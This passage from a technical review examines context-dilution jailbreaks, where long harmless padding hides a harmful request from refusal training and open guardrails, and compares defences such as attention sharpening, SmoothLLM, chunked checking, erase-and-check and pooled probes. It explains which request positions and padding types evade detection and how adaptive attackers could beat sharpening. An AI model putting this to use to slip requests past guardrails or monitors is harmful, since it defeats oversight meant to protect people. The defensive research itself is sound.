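The guardrail labels a text unsafe when the margin is above zero. If the two labels are the only options, a margin of 2 means an 88% probability of "unsafe", and a margin of −1 means 27%. As padding grew, the average margin on unsafe texts shrank in all six guardrails, and many margins fell below zero in several of them. When the sample filled the whole text, the margins did not consistently decline.

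To test the links between these steps, they averaged the results for each guardrail at each length, which gave 48 data points. After controlling for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and the margin, 0.83 between the margin and unsafe recall, and 0.56 between attention and unsafe recall. All three correlations are highly statistically significant.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Margin and recall are almost bound to correlate, because the sign of the margin determines the label. The 48 points come from only six models, and once length is accounted for, much of the remaining variation is probably between models. A guardrail that attends more to unsafe text may detect more of it for other reasons, such as better training. Chen and colleagues say the correlations don't establish strict causality.

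Two interventions provide more direct evidence. At 8,192 words and above, the six guardrails caught 47.8% of the unsafe texts in this experiment. When the researchers hid the padding, so that the model could attend only to the sample and the standard parts of the prompt, the guardrails caught 70.2%. When the researchers hid the sample and kept an equal amount of padding, the guardrails caught 24.0%, so shortening the visible text doesn't help by itself. But hiding the padding both returns attention to the sample and removes any signal of safety that the padding carries, and the test doesn't show which matters more.

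### Heads that still favour the unsafe text

The second intervention changed a small set of attention heads. To find them, Chen and colleagues compared how much attention a head gives each token of the unsafe sample with how much it gives each token of padding:

σ = (attention to the sample ÷ its tokens) / (attention to the padding ÷ its tokens)

A head with σ = 1 treats the two alike. σ is e^d in the earlier formula for the attention share. They ranked all the heads by σ at each length, averaged the ranks, and kept the top 5%. Most of these heads were between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers.

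These heads favoured the unsafe sample's tokens at every length, but when the padding has thousands of times as many tokens, it can still receive most of their attention. In a related measurement at 32,768 words, the 5% of heads that best picked out the unsafe text gave it an average of 3% to 15% of their attention, depending on the guardrail.

Each guardrail is a fine-tuned version of a general model, and fine-tuning seems to have mostly strengthened heads that could already find the relevant passage, rather than creating new ones. At the longest length, each guardrail and its general model ranked their heads similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96, but the leading heads gave unsafe text 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention in the guardrail. Fine-tuning also raised attention to harmful text at lengths far beyond those typical of guardrail training, though not enough to prevent the failures.

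When the researchers multiplied the selected heads' attention to the sample by two, four and eight, unsafe recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This is causal evidence that the selected heads contribute to detection, but random heads are a weak control here too, since multiplying a very small amount of attention changes little. The gain is also much smaller than the 22 points from hiding the padding, so most of the loss must involve other heads, earlier tokens or the padding's own influence. The experiment required knowing where the unsafe text was, but Chen and colleagues also developed two defences that don't require this. One sharpens the attention of these heads, and the other checks the text in chunks.

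### Position, topic and type of padding

Guardrails detected unsafe samples more reliably at the beginning or end of the text than in the middle. For prompts, the difference grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. It narrowed at 32,768 words, where recall for samples at the very end dropped sharply. For replies of every length, guardrails detected samples at the beginning most reliably.

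A guardrail is more likely to catch a request at the beginning than in the middle, but in NINJA, Llama-3.1-8B was most vulnerable to a request at the beginning. Qwen2.5-7B often ignored a request in the middle and wrote about the padding. Combining a guardrail with refusal training could therefore leave an attacker without a position that works well against both.

Guardrails had 1.7 to 4.5 points higher unsafe recall with padding on a related topic than with random padding, except for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which did better with random padding. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps guardrails sensitive to the risk. In the jailbreak studies, by contrast, on-topic padding usually helped attackers.

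She et al. report that relevant documents tend to disturb guardrails more than random ones. This seems to contradict the finding above, but the two studies mostly agree on individual models. In both, relevant text was worse for the GPT-oss family and random text was worse for Llama Guard 4, though the studies conflict on Llama Guard 3. In each study, the topic of the padding had a modest effect compared with adding any padding at all.

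Recall also declined with padding other than English Wikipedia. With chat logs, the six guardrails' average unsafe recall fell from 69% at 256 words to 27% at 32,768. It fell from 84% to 49% with program code and from 72% to 39% with Chinese Wikipedia. Recall was highest in code at every length reported, perhaps because a request in plain English stands out more there. These averages are based on only about 50 unsafe samples per length, so the differences between types of padding are uncertain.

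Chen and colleagues also tested the six guardrails on 960 prompts built like NINJA's, averaging about 4,600 words. The guardrails caught 65% of these prompts on average, ranging from 35% for NemotronGuardV2 to 93% for Qwen3Guard in its strict setting. Five of the six caught a larger share of many-shot jailbreaks, even though those prompts averaged 26,000 words. The sixth, YuFeng-XGuard, mostly gave invalid outputs on them. The five higher catch rates support Shah and colleagues' argument that a filter can more easily find harmful material when it runs through the whole prompt. Neither set contained safe prompts, so the figures don't show how often the guardrails would wrongly flag similar harmless texts.

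A guardrail that checks replies could avoid much of the padding, because a harmful answer may be short even when the prompt is long, but this depends on what else the guardrail reads. She and colleagues kept the reply the same and added the retrieved documents to the guardrail's input, which changed 8.4% of verdicts. In a hand-labelled sample of 150 changed verdicts, 64% had gone from right to wrong.

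### General models asked to find harm

Some developers use a general language model as a guardrail by instructing it how to judge a text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested a similar task by asking Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to list the harmful sentences in a prompt. Most of the sentences came from social media, and they repeated each setting 128 times with a different selection of sentences each time.

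To test dilution, they kept the number of harmful sentences the same and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. All three models again missed more of the harmful sentences as the list grew, and a larger share of the sentences they flagged were harmless.

Besides losing attention, the models may miss harmful sentences in a long list because they become stricter about what they flag. When they judged one sentence at a time, they flagged far too many. Llama-3-8B, for instance, flagged 71% of the sentences in a hate-speech collection, although only 38% were hateful. In a long list, the models flagged roughly the right number but often chose the wrong sentences. Suppose a model detects 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It would flag 9 sentences in a list of 10 harmful and 10 harmless ones, but 27 if the list had 190 harmless ones instead. If it became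 strict enough to flag only about 10 in the longer list, it would miss more of the harmful ones, even if it read every sentence as carefully as before.

The models also found explicit harm more easily than implicit harm. When judging single sentences, Qwen2.5-7B caught 87% of the explicitly offensive ones and 59% of the implicitly offensive ones. The request in a context-dilution jailbreak is explicit, so it should be one of the easier cases. But harmful sentences made up at least 5% of most of these lists, and a jailbreak's request can be a far smaller part of the text.

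Larger general models can do much better on far longer prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini 2.5 models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To make the long harmful prompts, they placed a harmful request before, after or within a large amount of code. They made long harmless prompts similarly, and these averaged over 900,000 tokens.

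| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |

Flash and Pro missed no more attacks in the long prompts than in the short ones. They also flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless long prompts, so they weren't labelling everything unsafe. The short and long tests used different requests, which may explain the slight improvement on long prompts. Flash-Lite, a smaller model in the same family, missed more than half of the long attacks despite doing better than Pro on short ones. The last row shows a probe, a small classifier that reads another model's activations. It averages its score over every token, so a short request has almost no effect on the result.

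The padding in this test was code, the kind the six open guardrails handled best. It isn't clear whether Flash and Pro would do as well if ordinary prose on the same topic surrounded the request.

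## Can a defence raise attention to the harmful span?

If a long text weakens refusal by drawing attention away from the request, the most direct defence is to restore that attention. But a deployed model has no label marking the harmful span, so the defence must adjust attention using a general rule that happens to favour the request. Researchers have tried such rules both in guardrails and in the models that answer requests. The guardrail tests used long padding, but the tests on answering models used almost none.

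### Dividing the scores by a temperature

Hu and colleagues designed a defence called Attention Sharpening to counter the attention slipping they had measured in jailbreaks. It divides the scores by a softmax temperature T below the usual value of 1, which widens the gaps between them. As the model writes its reply, each head divides its attention between the prompt and the reply so far. If a head gives the prompt a total weight of P, the defence changes the weight of prompt token i to

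wᵢ = P · e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T))

P stays the same, so the defence only moves attention around within the prompt.

In the formula for the attention share, dividing the scores by T changes the request's lead from d to d/T. In the earlier example, a 20-token request with d = 3 in a 20,000-token text got 2.0% of the weight. At T = 0.5 its lead becomes 6, so each request token gets as much weight as about 400 padding tokens instead of 20, and the request's share rises to 28.8%.

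Longer texts need a lower temperature. To keep the 69% share that the request had at 200 tokens, T would have to be 0.56 at 2,000 tokens, 0.39 at 20,000 and 0.26 at a million. A fixed temperature is therefore either too high for the longest texts or lower than short ones need.

### Padding that outranks the request

Sharpening increases attention to the highest-scoring tokens, which may not be in the request. Suppose 50 of the padding tokens score 4 points above the rest of the padding, and so one point above the request. The table compares this with the original example and with a version where the 50 tokens score only 2 points above the rest of the padding.

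| Temperature | Request's share, even padding | With 50 tokens at +2 | With 50 tokens at +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 26.3% | 4.6% |
| 0.2 | almost 100% | 98.3% | 0.3% |

When the 50 tokens outrank the request, mild sharpening still helps a little because it takes weight from the 19,930 ordinary padding tokens. The request's share peaks at 4.9% when T is about 0.56. Below that, the request loses share to the 50 tokens, and at T = 0.2 it has less attention than without the defence. Strong sharpening helps only if the request already outranks the other tokens.

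Attention sinks can cause the same problem. In the earlier example with a sink, the request had 1.8% of the weight at 20,000 tokens. If the defence also sharpens the sink's score, then at T = 0.5 the sink gets more than 99% of the weight and the request's share falls to 0.15%. The request's weight still rises relative to the padding's, and the sink adds almost nothing to the head's output, but the head passes on much less information about the request than before.

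### Results on short jailbreaks

Hu and colleagues tested Attention Sharpening on four open models with prompts that had already jailbroken them. The prompts came from 100 AdvBench requests and four attacks: optimised suffixes, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking. The researchers used AlpacaEval to check whether the models remained useful. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. The researchers ran the same tests on two earlier defences, Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM, which alter the prompt.

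| Model | Attack success, Attention Sharpening | Attack success, Token Highlighter | Attack success, SmoothLLM | Win rate, no defence | Win rate, Attention Sharpening | Win rate, Token Highlighter | Win rate, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 76% | 64% | 79.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 64% | 26% | 79.1 | 76.0 | 80.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 28% | 9% | 86.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 67.1 |
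| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 25% | 17% | 87.1 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 71.7 |
| Average | 51% | 48% | 29% | 83.2 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 66.1 |

Attention Sharpening stopped about half of the attacks and lowered the average win rate by 2.4 points. Token Highlighter had a higher win rate on every model and stopped slightly more attacks on average, so Attention Sharpening's main advantage is that it uses less compute. SmoothLLM stopped the most attacks but made the models much less useful.

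The success rate without a defence is 100% only because the researchers selected prompts that had worked. The models' output is partly random, so some of these prompts would probably have failed on a second try even with no defence. The true effect of all three defences may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

The comparison with SmoothLLM is also uneven. Hu and colleagues tried to tune the defences to similar attack success rates, but even the mildest SmoothLLM setting they tested, which changes 12.5% of the characters, was much stronger than the other two defences. A milder setting might have preserved more of the win rate.

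None of the attacks used long harmless padding. The optimised suffixes had 60 tokens, and the many-shot prompts had only eight examples because longer prompts exceeded the available memory. A fairly small amount of text draws attention away from the request in these prompts, whereas thousands of ordinary tokens may each draw away a little in a context-dilution jailbreak.

It is also unclear from the success rates why the attacks failed. Hu and colleagues suggest that sharpening could either return attention to the request, which would restore refusal, or concentrate it on the surrounding text, so that the model misses the request and writes about something else. Either would stop the attack, but a model that misses requests would also fail people who ask harmless questions about long documents. Reporting the non-refusal rate alongside the success rate would distinguish restored refusals from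 missed requests.

### Changing the prompt instead of the attention

*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) is based on the observation that successful jailbreaks often get the model to begin its reply with agreement. The method calculates how likely the model is to begin with a fixed sentence that offers help. It then measures how much each prompt token affects that probability, using the size of the gradient with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. Finally, it shrinks the embeddings of the most influential tokens. In the comparison above, it halved the embeddings of the top 25% of tokens.

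Shrinking the tokens keeps some of their meaning. Deleting them would be simpler, but earlier work found that deletion makes replies to harmless prompts considerably worse.

Token Highlighter is probably better suited to attacks whose success depends mostly on a few tokens. In the 20,000-token example, 25% of the text is 5,000 tokens. Even if the method picked only padding and removed it completely, about 15,000 padding tokens would remain, and the request's share would rise only from 2.0% to 2.6%. The method could also pick tokens in the request, since they too affect whether the model agrees to help, and shrinking them could make the request harder to recognise.

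SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It returns a harmful reply if more than half of the replies are harmful, and a harmless one otherwise. Robey and colleagues designed it after finding that changing 10% of the characters in an optimised suffix could cut the suffix's success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%.

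Padding doesn't rely on an exact string of characters that SmoothLLM's random changes could break. The changes affect the request and the padding at the same rate, so the request's share of the text stays the same. However, SmoothLLM also reduced the success of PAIR, which produces readable prompts, so the defence doesn't work only by breaking fragile suffixes.

The vote itself could help against some context-dilution jailbreaks. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful reply 30% of the time and the random changes make no difference. With 20 copies, the chance that more than half of the replies are harmful is 1.7%. But if the prompt works 60% of the time, that chance is 76%, so the vote makes the attack more reliable. Voting also requires a judge that can tell whether each reply is harmful, and a service with a reliable judge could block harmful replies without a vote.

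Robey and colleagues describe the drop in normal performance as small but not negligible. The 17-point fall in win rate in the later comparison is much larger. The two papers measured usefulness with different benchmarks, and the size of the drop also depends on how much text SmoothLLM changes.

### Sharpening only selected heads

Chen and colleagues' method, Attention-Head Sharpening, sharpens only a small fraction of a guardrail's attention heads. They choose the heads that most consistently gave unsafe text more attention per token than padding in their earlier measurements. They exclude heads that attend mainly to a sink, since these give very little attention to the unsafe text. If a chosen head gives each unsafe token σ times the attention of a padding token, a temperature of τ changes this ratio to σ^(1/τ). With τ = 0.5, a ratio of 20 becomes 400.

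In their direct test of these heads, even an eightfold increase in attention to the unsafe text raised unsafe recall by only 6.4 points. At the longest length, that increase would raise the unsafe text's share of attention in heads of this kind from 3–15% to 20–59%, once the weights again sum to 1. But the test changed only what the last token received. Attention-Head Sharpening applies to every token, so it can also affect the information that earlier tokens gather and pass on.

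Chen and colleagues tried sharpening 1%, 5% or 10% of the heads at four temperatures. They scored the results with F1, which combines unsafe recall with precision (the fraction of texts labelled unsafe that are unsafe). The table gives the average F1 of six guardrails with 10% of the heads sharpened.

| Temperature | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 82.7 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
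| 0.7 | 84.1 | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| 0.5 | 83.7 | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.3 | 82.1 | 70.6 | 54.5 |
| 0.1 | 79.0 | 65.8 | 48.6 |

At the longest length, the best of these settings recovered 16 of the 42 points lost relative to 256 words. The strongest sharpening did worse than moderate sharpening at every length, and at 256 words it did worse than no sharpening at all. This is consistent with the example with high-scoring padding, though very low temperatures could also disrupt the heads in other ways. The simple formula also predicts that longer texts need lower temperatures, but a temperature of 0.5 was best at both 4,096 and 32,768 words. This may be because the formula assumes that all padding scores the same.

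The final version uses the best setting for each guardrail, text length and type of text (prompt or reply), selected using 70% of the samples in the paper's benchmark. The guardrail first checks a text normally. If it doesn't label the text unsafe, it checks again with the chosen heads sharpened. On five sets of long texts, this raised the average score from 61.8 to 74.3. The score was F1 on three of the sets and unsafe recall on the other two, which contained only attacks.

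One of those sets contains the 960 prompts modelled on NINJA, the closest match to a context-dilution jailbreak.

| Guardrail | NINJA prompts caught, original | NINJA prompts caught, sharpened | Average gain on all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 60.3% | 80.7% | 11.5 points |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 35.2% | 53.0% | 28.1 points |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 53.5% | 66.6% | 26.8 points |
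| PolyGuard-7B | 75.7% | 80.6% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 92.5% | 95.7% | 1.6 points |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 72.7% | 74.4% | 6.2 points |
| Average | 65.0% | 75.2% | 12.6 points |

The guardrails still missed a quarter of these prompts on average. Nearly three quarters of the total gain across all five sets came from the two Nemotron guardrails, which initially scored very low on long replies. Guardrails that already handled long texts well gained little.

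The second check never overturns an "unsafe" verdict, so it can only increase the number of attacks caught. That increase is meaningful only if false alarms stay low. In the main benchmark, the guardrails wrongly flagged 16.9% of safe texts before sharpening and 21.9% afterwards. In the two sets of long replies, false alarms fell from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. Adding "unsafe" verdicts should not reduce false alarms. The decrease probably comes from texts on which the first check gave an invalid output, which counted as an error. Some of the improvement may therefore come from getting a usable answer rather than from better detection.

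Average F1 also rose with padding from sources other than Wikipedia, by 12.0 points with chat logs, 8.6 with program code and 10.5 with Chinese text.

### Learning which heads to rescale

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a defence that learns which attention heads to change in a model that answers requests. It multiplies a head's whole output by a number between one fifth and five. A small learned function calculates this number from the head's query at each token, so the defence can turn the same head up in one prompt and down in another. The rest of the model stays fixed.

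Training has three stages. The first learns scaling functions for all heads. The second keeps adjusting them while learning which 20% of heads to keep scaling. The third fixes that choice and refines the functions for the selected heads. The training data pairs harmful prompts with refusals in the model's own style, and harmless prompts with the model's ordinary replies. After training, the defence acts only while the model reads the prompt, but the changed internal states still influence the reply.

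AttentionSwitch leaves the attention weights inside each head unchanged, so it doesn't directly raise attention to a harmful span. Multiplying a head's output by five multiplies the contributions of both the request and the padding to the refusal component. In the earlier 20,000-token example, where the padding pushed slightly against refusal, the total would go from −0.18 to about −0.9, making refusal less likely. Dividing the output by five would bring the total close to zero. The defence could therefore weaken heads that the padding dominates or strengthen heads that still favour the request. It could also indirectly change attention in later layers, because their queries and keys depend on the outputs of earlier heads.

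Obidov and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on 2,115 harmful prompts, evenly divided among nine attack types.

| Average of five models | No defence | 30 training examples | 120 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 71.2% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary instructions answered | 99.1% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Harmless prompts with alarming wording refused | 8.6% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
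| Score on MMLU | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |

Both the choice of heads and the flexible scaling contributed to the results. With 30 training examples, the full method refused 96.6% of harmful prompts. The refusal rate fell to 92.3% when every head was scaled, and to 82.9% when each selected head had a fixed multiplier.

The defence also worked on kinds of attack absent from its training data. When its only harmful training examples were plain requests, it still refused 96.4% of harmful test prompts. This is encouraging for defending against context dilution, since refusal training also consists mostly of plain requests.

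But none of the nine attack types used to test AttentionSwitch involved long padding. Six used optimised strings of tokens, and the others were plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and PAIR. The harmless tests were mostly short instructions and multiple-choice questions. Like ordinary refusal training, AttentionSwitch could fail on long inputs because its training didn't include them. Training on 30 short examples took about a minute per model on average, so adding long examples should be practical, although each would take more time and memory.

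### Cost and access

| Defence | What it protects | Extra cost | Needs the model's internals | Tested with long harmless padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Sharpening | Answering model | No extra passes through the model | Yes | No |
| Token Highlighter | Answering model | One extra forward and one backward pass | Yes | No |
| SmoothLLM | Answering model | 20 copies of each prompt in the comparison above | No | No |
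| Attention-Head Sharpening | Guardrail | 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens to process | Yes | Yes, up to 32,768 words |
| AttentionSwitch | Answering model | Short training, then about 3% more time per reply | Yes | No |

Hu and colleagues estimated the overhead of the first three defences by counting passes through the model rather than timing them. Attention Sharpening must still calculate the original total weight on the prompt and the new weights, so its actual overhead may not be exactly zero.

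Long prompts make the two older defences need much more computation or memory. With 20 copies of a 20,000-token prompt, SmoothLLM has to process 400,000 tokens. Token Highlighter has to store gradients, which roughly doubles the total memory needed. According to Hu and colleagues' memory formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 numbers would need about 33 GB for a 200-token prompt and 110 GB for a 20,000-token one, which is more than the 80 GB on the graphics processor they used.

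Changing a model's attention heads requires internal access, which a company has when it runs its own model, whether or not it publishes the model. A business that uses the model through an online service usually lacks this access, which leaves it with defences like SmoothLLM that only change the input.

### Ordinary work with long documents

Sharpening an answering model's attention could make it worse at tasks that draw on many parts of a text. If one passage scores a point higher than another, each of its tokens gets 2.7 times the weight at an attention temperature of T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5 and 148 times at T = 0.2. At T = 0.2, a summary might rely on a few passages and leave out most of the document. But sharpening could help a model answer a question when only one passage is relevant.

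The published tests don't measure either effect. AlpacaEval consists of short instructions, so we can't infer much from the 2.4-point fall in win rate about summarising a report or comparing several contracts. Guardrails avoid much of this problem because they only need to produce a label. Sharpening a guardrail is therefore safer, but it doesn't make the answering model refuse more often.

### Attackers who adapt

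An attacker who knows about a defence can design prompts to get around it. Hu and colleagues tested this by optimising suffixes directly against models with Attention Sharpening. The average attack success rate was 42% without the defence, 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Most of the reduction came from the more vulnerable models. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 63% to 11% at the lowest temperature, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 11% to 9%.

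These results are better than the example with high-scoring padding might suggest, since an optimiser could in principle look for tokens that score higher than the request. It may have failed to find them within its 2,000 steps, or the tokens that drew the most attention may have prevented the model from giving a harmful answer. But the test covered only 60-token suffixes. Long padding gives an attacker far more room for text that competes with the request, and sharpening would increase the effect of any text that scored higher than the request.

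Obidov and colleagues ran adaptive versions of the suffix attack and PAIR. Averaged over the five models and both attacks, AttentionSwitch raised the refusal rate from 59% to 85%. PAIR was harder to stop, with a refusal rate of 82% compared with 89% for optimised suffixes. It is also more relevant because it writes readable prose, as context-dilution attackers do. Chen and colleagues did not test attackers who knew which guardrail heads their defence sharpened.

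## Can a defence check the text in pieces or at every position?

Sharpening is meant to restore the weight a request loses inside a long text. A guardrail can avoid much of that loss by checking the text in short pieces, because a 20-word request makes up 0.06% of a 32,768-word text but 16% of a 128-word piece. Other defences act at every token, so they don't depend on attention reaching one distant passage.

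### Splitting the text

Chunked detection splits a text of L words into pieces of W words, and the guardrail labels each piece separately. If it labels any piece unsafe, the whole text counts as unsafe. The method needs no access to the guardrail's internals, so it also works with guardrails available only as an online service.

The earlier masking test by Chen and colleagues is a rough guide to how much splitting might help. Hiding all the padding raised unsafe recall from 47.8% to only 70.2%, and splitting can't be relied on to fix the remaining failures.

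Chen and colleagues tried splitting texts into pieces of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words. For texts of 32,768 words, checking the whole text gave an average F1 of 40.2, while checking 256-word pieces gave 78.1. Pieces of 128 words worked best for texts of 512 to 16,384 words. For texts of 256 words, every piece size did slightly worse than no splitting.

The final version therefore chooses the piece size by the text's length and by whether it is a prompt or a reply, and it can choose not to split. Like Attention-Head Sharpening, it runs only if a normal check has not already flagged the text. It raised the average score on the five sets of long texts from 61.8 to 83.6. Splitting with one fixed setting reached 82.2, so the tailored settings and the preliminary check added only 1.4 points.

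| Guardrail | NINJA prompts caught, whole text | NINJA prompts caught, split | Average gain on all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 60.3% | 99.3% | 26.4 points |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 35.2% | 67.7% | 40.0 points |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 53.5% | 70.0% | 40.0 points |
| PolyGuard-7B | 75.7% | 75.7% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 92.5% | 96.4% | 1.8 points |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 72.7% | 78.4% | 22.7 points |
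| Average | 65.0% | 81.3% | 21.8 points |

The two Nemotron guardrails account for about 60% of the total gain. PolyGuard's result on the NINJA prompts didn't change, probably because its selected setting at those lengths was not to split the text. Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain came from many-shot jailbreaks, where its catch rate rose from 11% to 100%. Before splitting, it gave invalid outputs on 88% of those prompts, so shorter inputs helped it produce a usable verdict as well as find the harm.

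A cut can also fall in the middle of the request. For an n-word request at a random position in text cut into W-word pieces, the chance of this is about (n − 1)/W, which is 15% for a 20-word request and 128-word pieces. Overlapping the pieces would prevent such splits. If each piece starts 108 words after the last, every 20-word request is complete in at least one piece, and the number of pieces grows by about 19%. Chen and colleagues used pieces that don't overlap.

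The full procedure processes 1.44 times as many tokens as a single check for a text of 256 words, and 2.94 times as many for one of 32,768 words. It reads the text twice, once in the normal check and once in pieces. The remaining tokens are presumably the guardrail's own instructions, which must be included with every piece.

### More pieces, more false alarms

Each extra piece is another chance to flag a harmless text by mistake, so the earlier formula for repeated attempts applies here. If the guardrail wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N pieces is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f = 1%, a harmless text of 32 pieces raises an alarm 27.5% of the time, and one of 128 pieces 72.4% of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate for a whole 32-piece text at 1%, f would have to be about 0.03%. A guardrail that gives a numerical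 score could use a stricter threshold for flagging longer texts, but it would then miss more harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues measured the false-alarm rates directly. The number of pieces is in brackets.

| Length of text | 64-word pieces | 128-word pieces | 256-word pieces | 512-word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% (4) | 17.8% (2) | 14.2% (1) | 14.2% (1) |
| 1,024 words | 30.8% (16) | 24.9% (8) | 20.8% (4) | 16.6% (2) |
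| 4,096 words | 44.3% (64) | 35.2% (32) | 27.8% (16) | 22.2% (8) |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% (512) | 57.7% (256) | 45.4% (128) | 34.9% (64) |

These rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts. With 64-word pieces, the growth from 4 to 64 pieces implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% per added piece, but the growth from 64 to 512 implies only about 0.2%. Errors probably cluster in certain texts and certain guardrails, so a text that has passed 64 checks is more likely than average to pass the next one.

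These rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Ordinary documents might cause fewer false alarms than the harmless samples, which came from safety benchmarks, some of which contain alarming but innocent requests. But ordinary documents could also cause more false alarms, because they have not been filtered as the padding was.

With the tailored settings, the false-alarm rate on the main benchmark rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. F1 still improved because more than half of the texts in that benchmark are unsafe. If only 10 of every 1,000 long texts were harmful, splitting would wrongly flag about 124 more harmless texts and catch at most 10 more harmful ones. A service could send flagged texts to a stronger classifier instead of blocking them, but this takes more computation.

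### A guarantee that long padding makes impractical

Chunked detection doesn't guarantee that the guardrail will flag any piece. Erase-and-check, a method from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), does give a guarantee. In its simplest form, it removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. A safety filter checks the original prompt and every shortened version, and the method rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

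If an attacker adds up to d tokens after a request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. The method therefore catches the attack whenever the filter would flag the request alone. This holds for any added text, including text the attacker optimised against the filter. A variant of the method handles a block inserted anywhere in the prompt by checking the prompt with each possible block of up to d tokens removed. That takes roughly n·d checks for a prompt of n tokens.

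The method suits short additions, such as a 20-token optimised suffix. If 19,980 tokens of padding follow a 20-token request, d must be at least 19,980. The filter then has to check 19,981 texts that average about 10,000 tokens each, so it processes about 200 million tokens, 10,000 times as many as in the prompt itself. If the padding can be on both sides, the defence has to check every continuous stretch of the text, and a 20,000-token text has about 200 million such stretches.

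False alarms would also become a serious problem with so many checks, since a single flagged stretch is enough to reject the prompt. Chunked detection needs less computation because it checks only a few hundred stretches of the text, but it gives up the guarantee.

### Averages, maximums and windows

A probe, a small classifier that reads another model's activations, can check every position with little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. It typically gives each token a score for harm, then combines the scores into one. This combining step, called pooling, largely determines whether padding can hide the request.

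Suppose each token in a 20-token request scores 10, each padding token scores −1, and the probe flags any text with a combined score above zero.

| Pooling method | 200 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.1 | −0.99 |
| Highest-scoring token | 10 | 10 |
| Harm-weighted average | 10.0 | 9.8 |

The harm-weighted average gives each token a softmax weight based on its own score:

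pooled score = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(τsᵢ) / Σ e^(τsⱼ)

The table uses τ = 1. A larger τ brings the result closer to the maximum.

Bosco and Srinivasan compared these methods on Falcon-Mamba-7B by adding harmless sentences after harmful prompts. When the detector fired, the defence strengthened the refusal direction. With an ordinary average and its original threshold, the detector still worked after two added sentences, and attack success was 2.5%. After four sentences, it fired on 81% of the prompts. After eight, it fired on 6%, and attack success was 90%.

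They then lowered the threshold to a level that about 1% of their harmless prompts exceeded. The averaging detector now fired on every harmful prompt with up to 256 added sentences. However, its average score levelled off near zero, which is above the new threshold of −18 and close to the average for the added sentences alone. The detector might therefore also flag a long harmless text made of the same sentences, unless the request had raised the scores of the sentences after it, which is possible in a model that carries information forward in a running state.

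The harm-weighted score stayed at about 57 through all 256 sentences, far above its threshold of 6. Enough padding would eventually dilute this score too, because its weights follow the same formula as the attention share. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore slightly overstate the result when they call the method dilution-invariant by construction. In the example above, where the request leads by 11 points, it would take 1.2 million padding tokens to reduce the request's share of the weight to half.

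The researchers also optimised a suffix to lower the averaging detector's score. At the original threshold, the detector flagged every harmful prompt without the suffix and none with it. The harm-weighted version still flagged them all, even with a suffix optimised directly against it. In all these tests the added text came after the request, where it can't change the request's activations. Padding before the request can change them, so the result may not hold for a request at the end of a long text.

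### From short prompts to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues compared pooling methods on much longer texts, in the test described earlier with cyberattack requests in code. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, and chose the thresholds without long prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
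|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned attention weights, with long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

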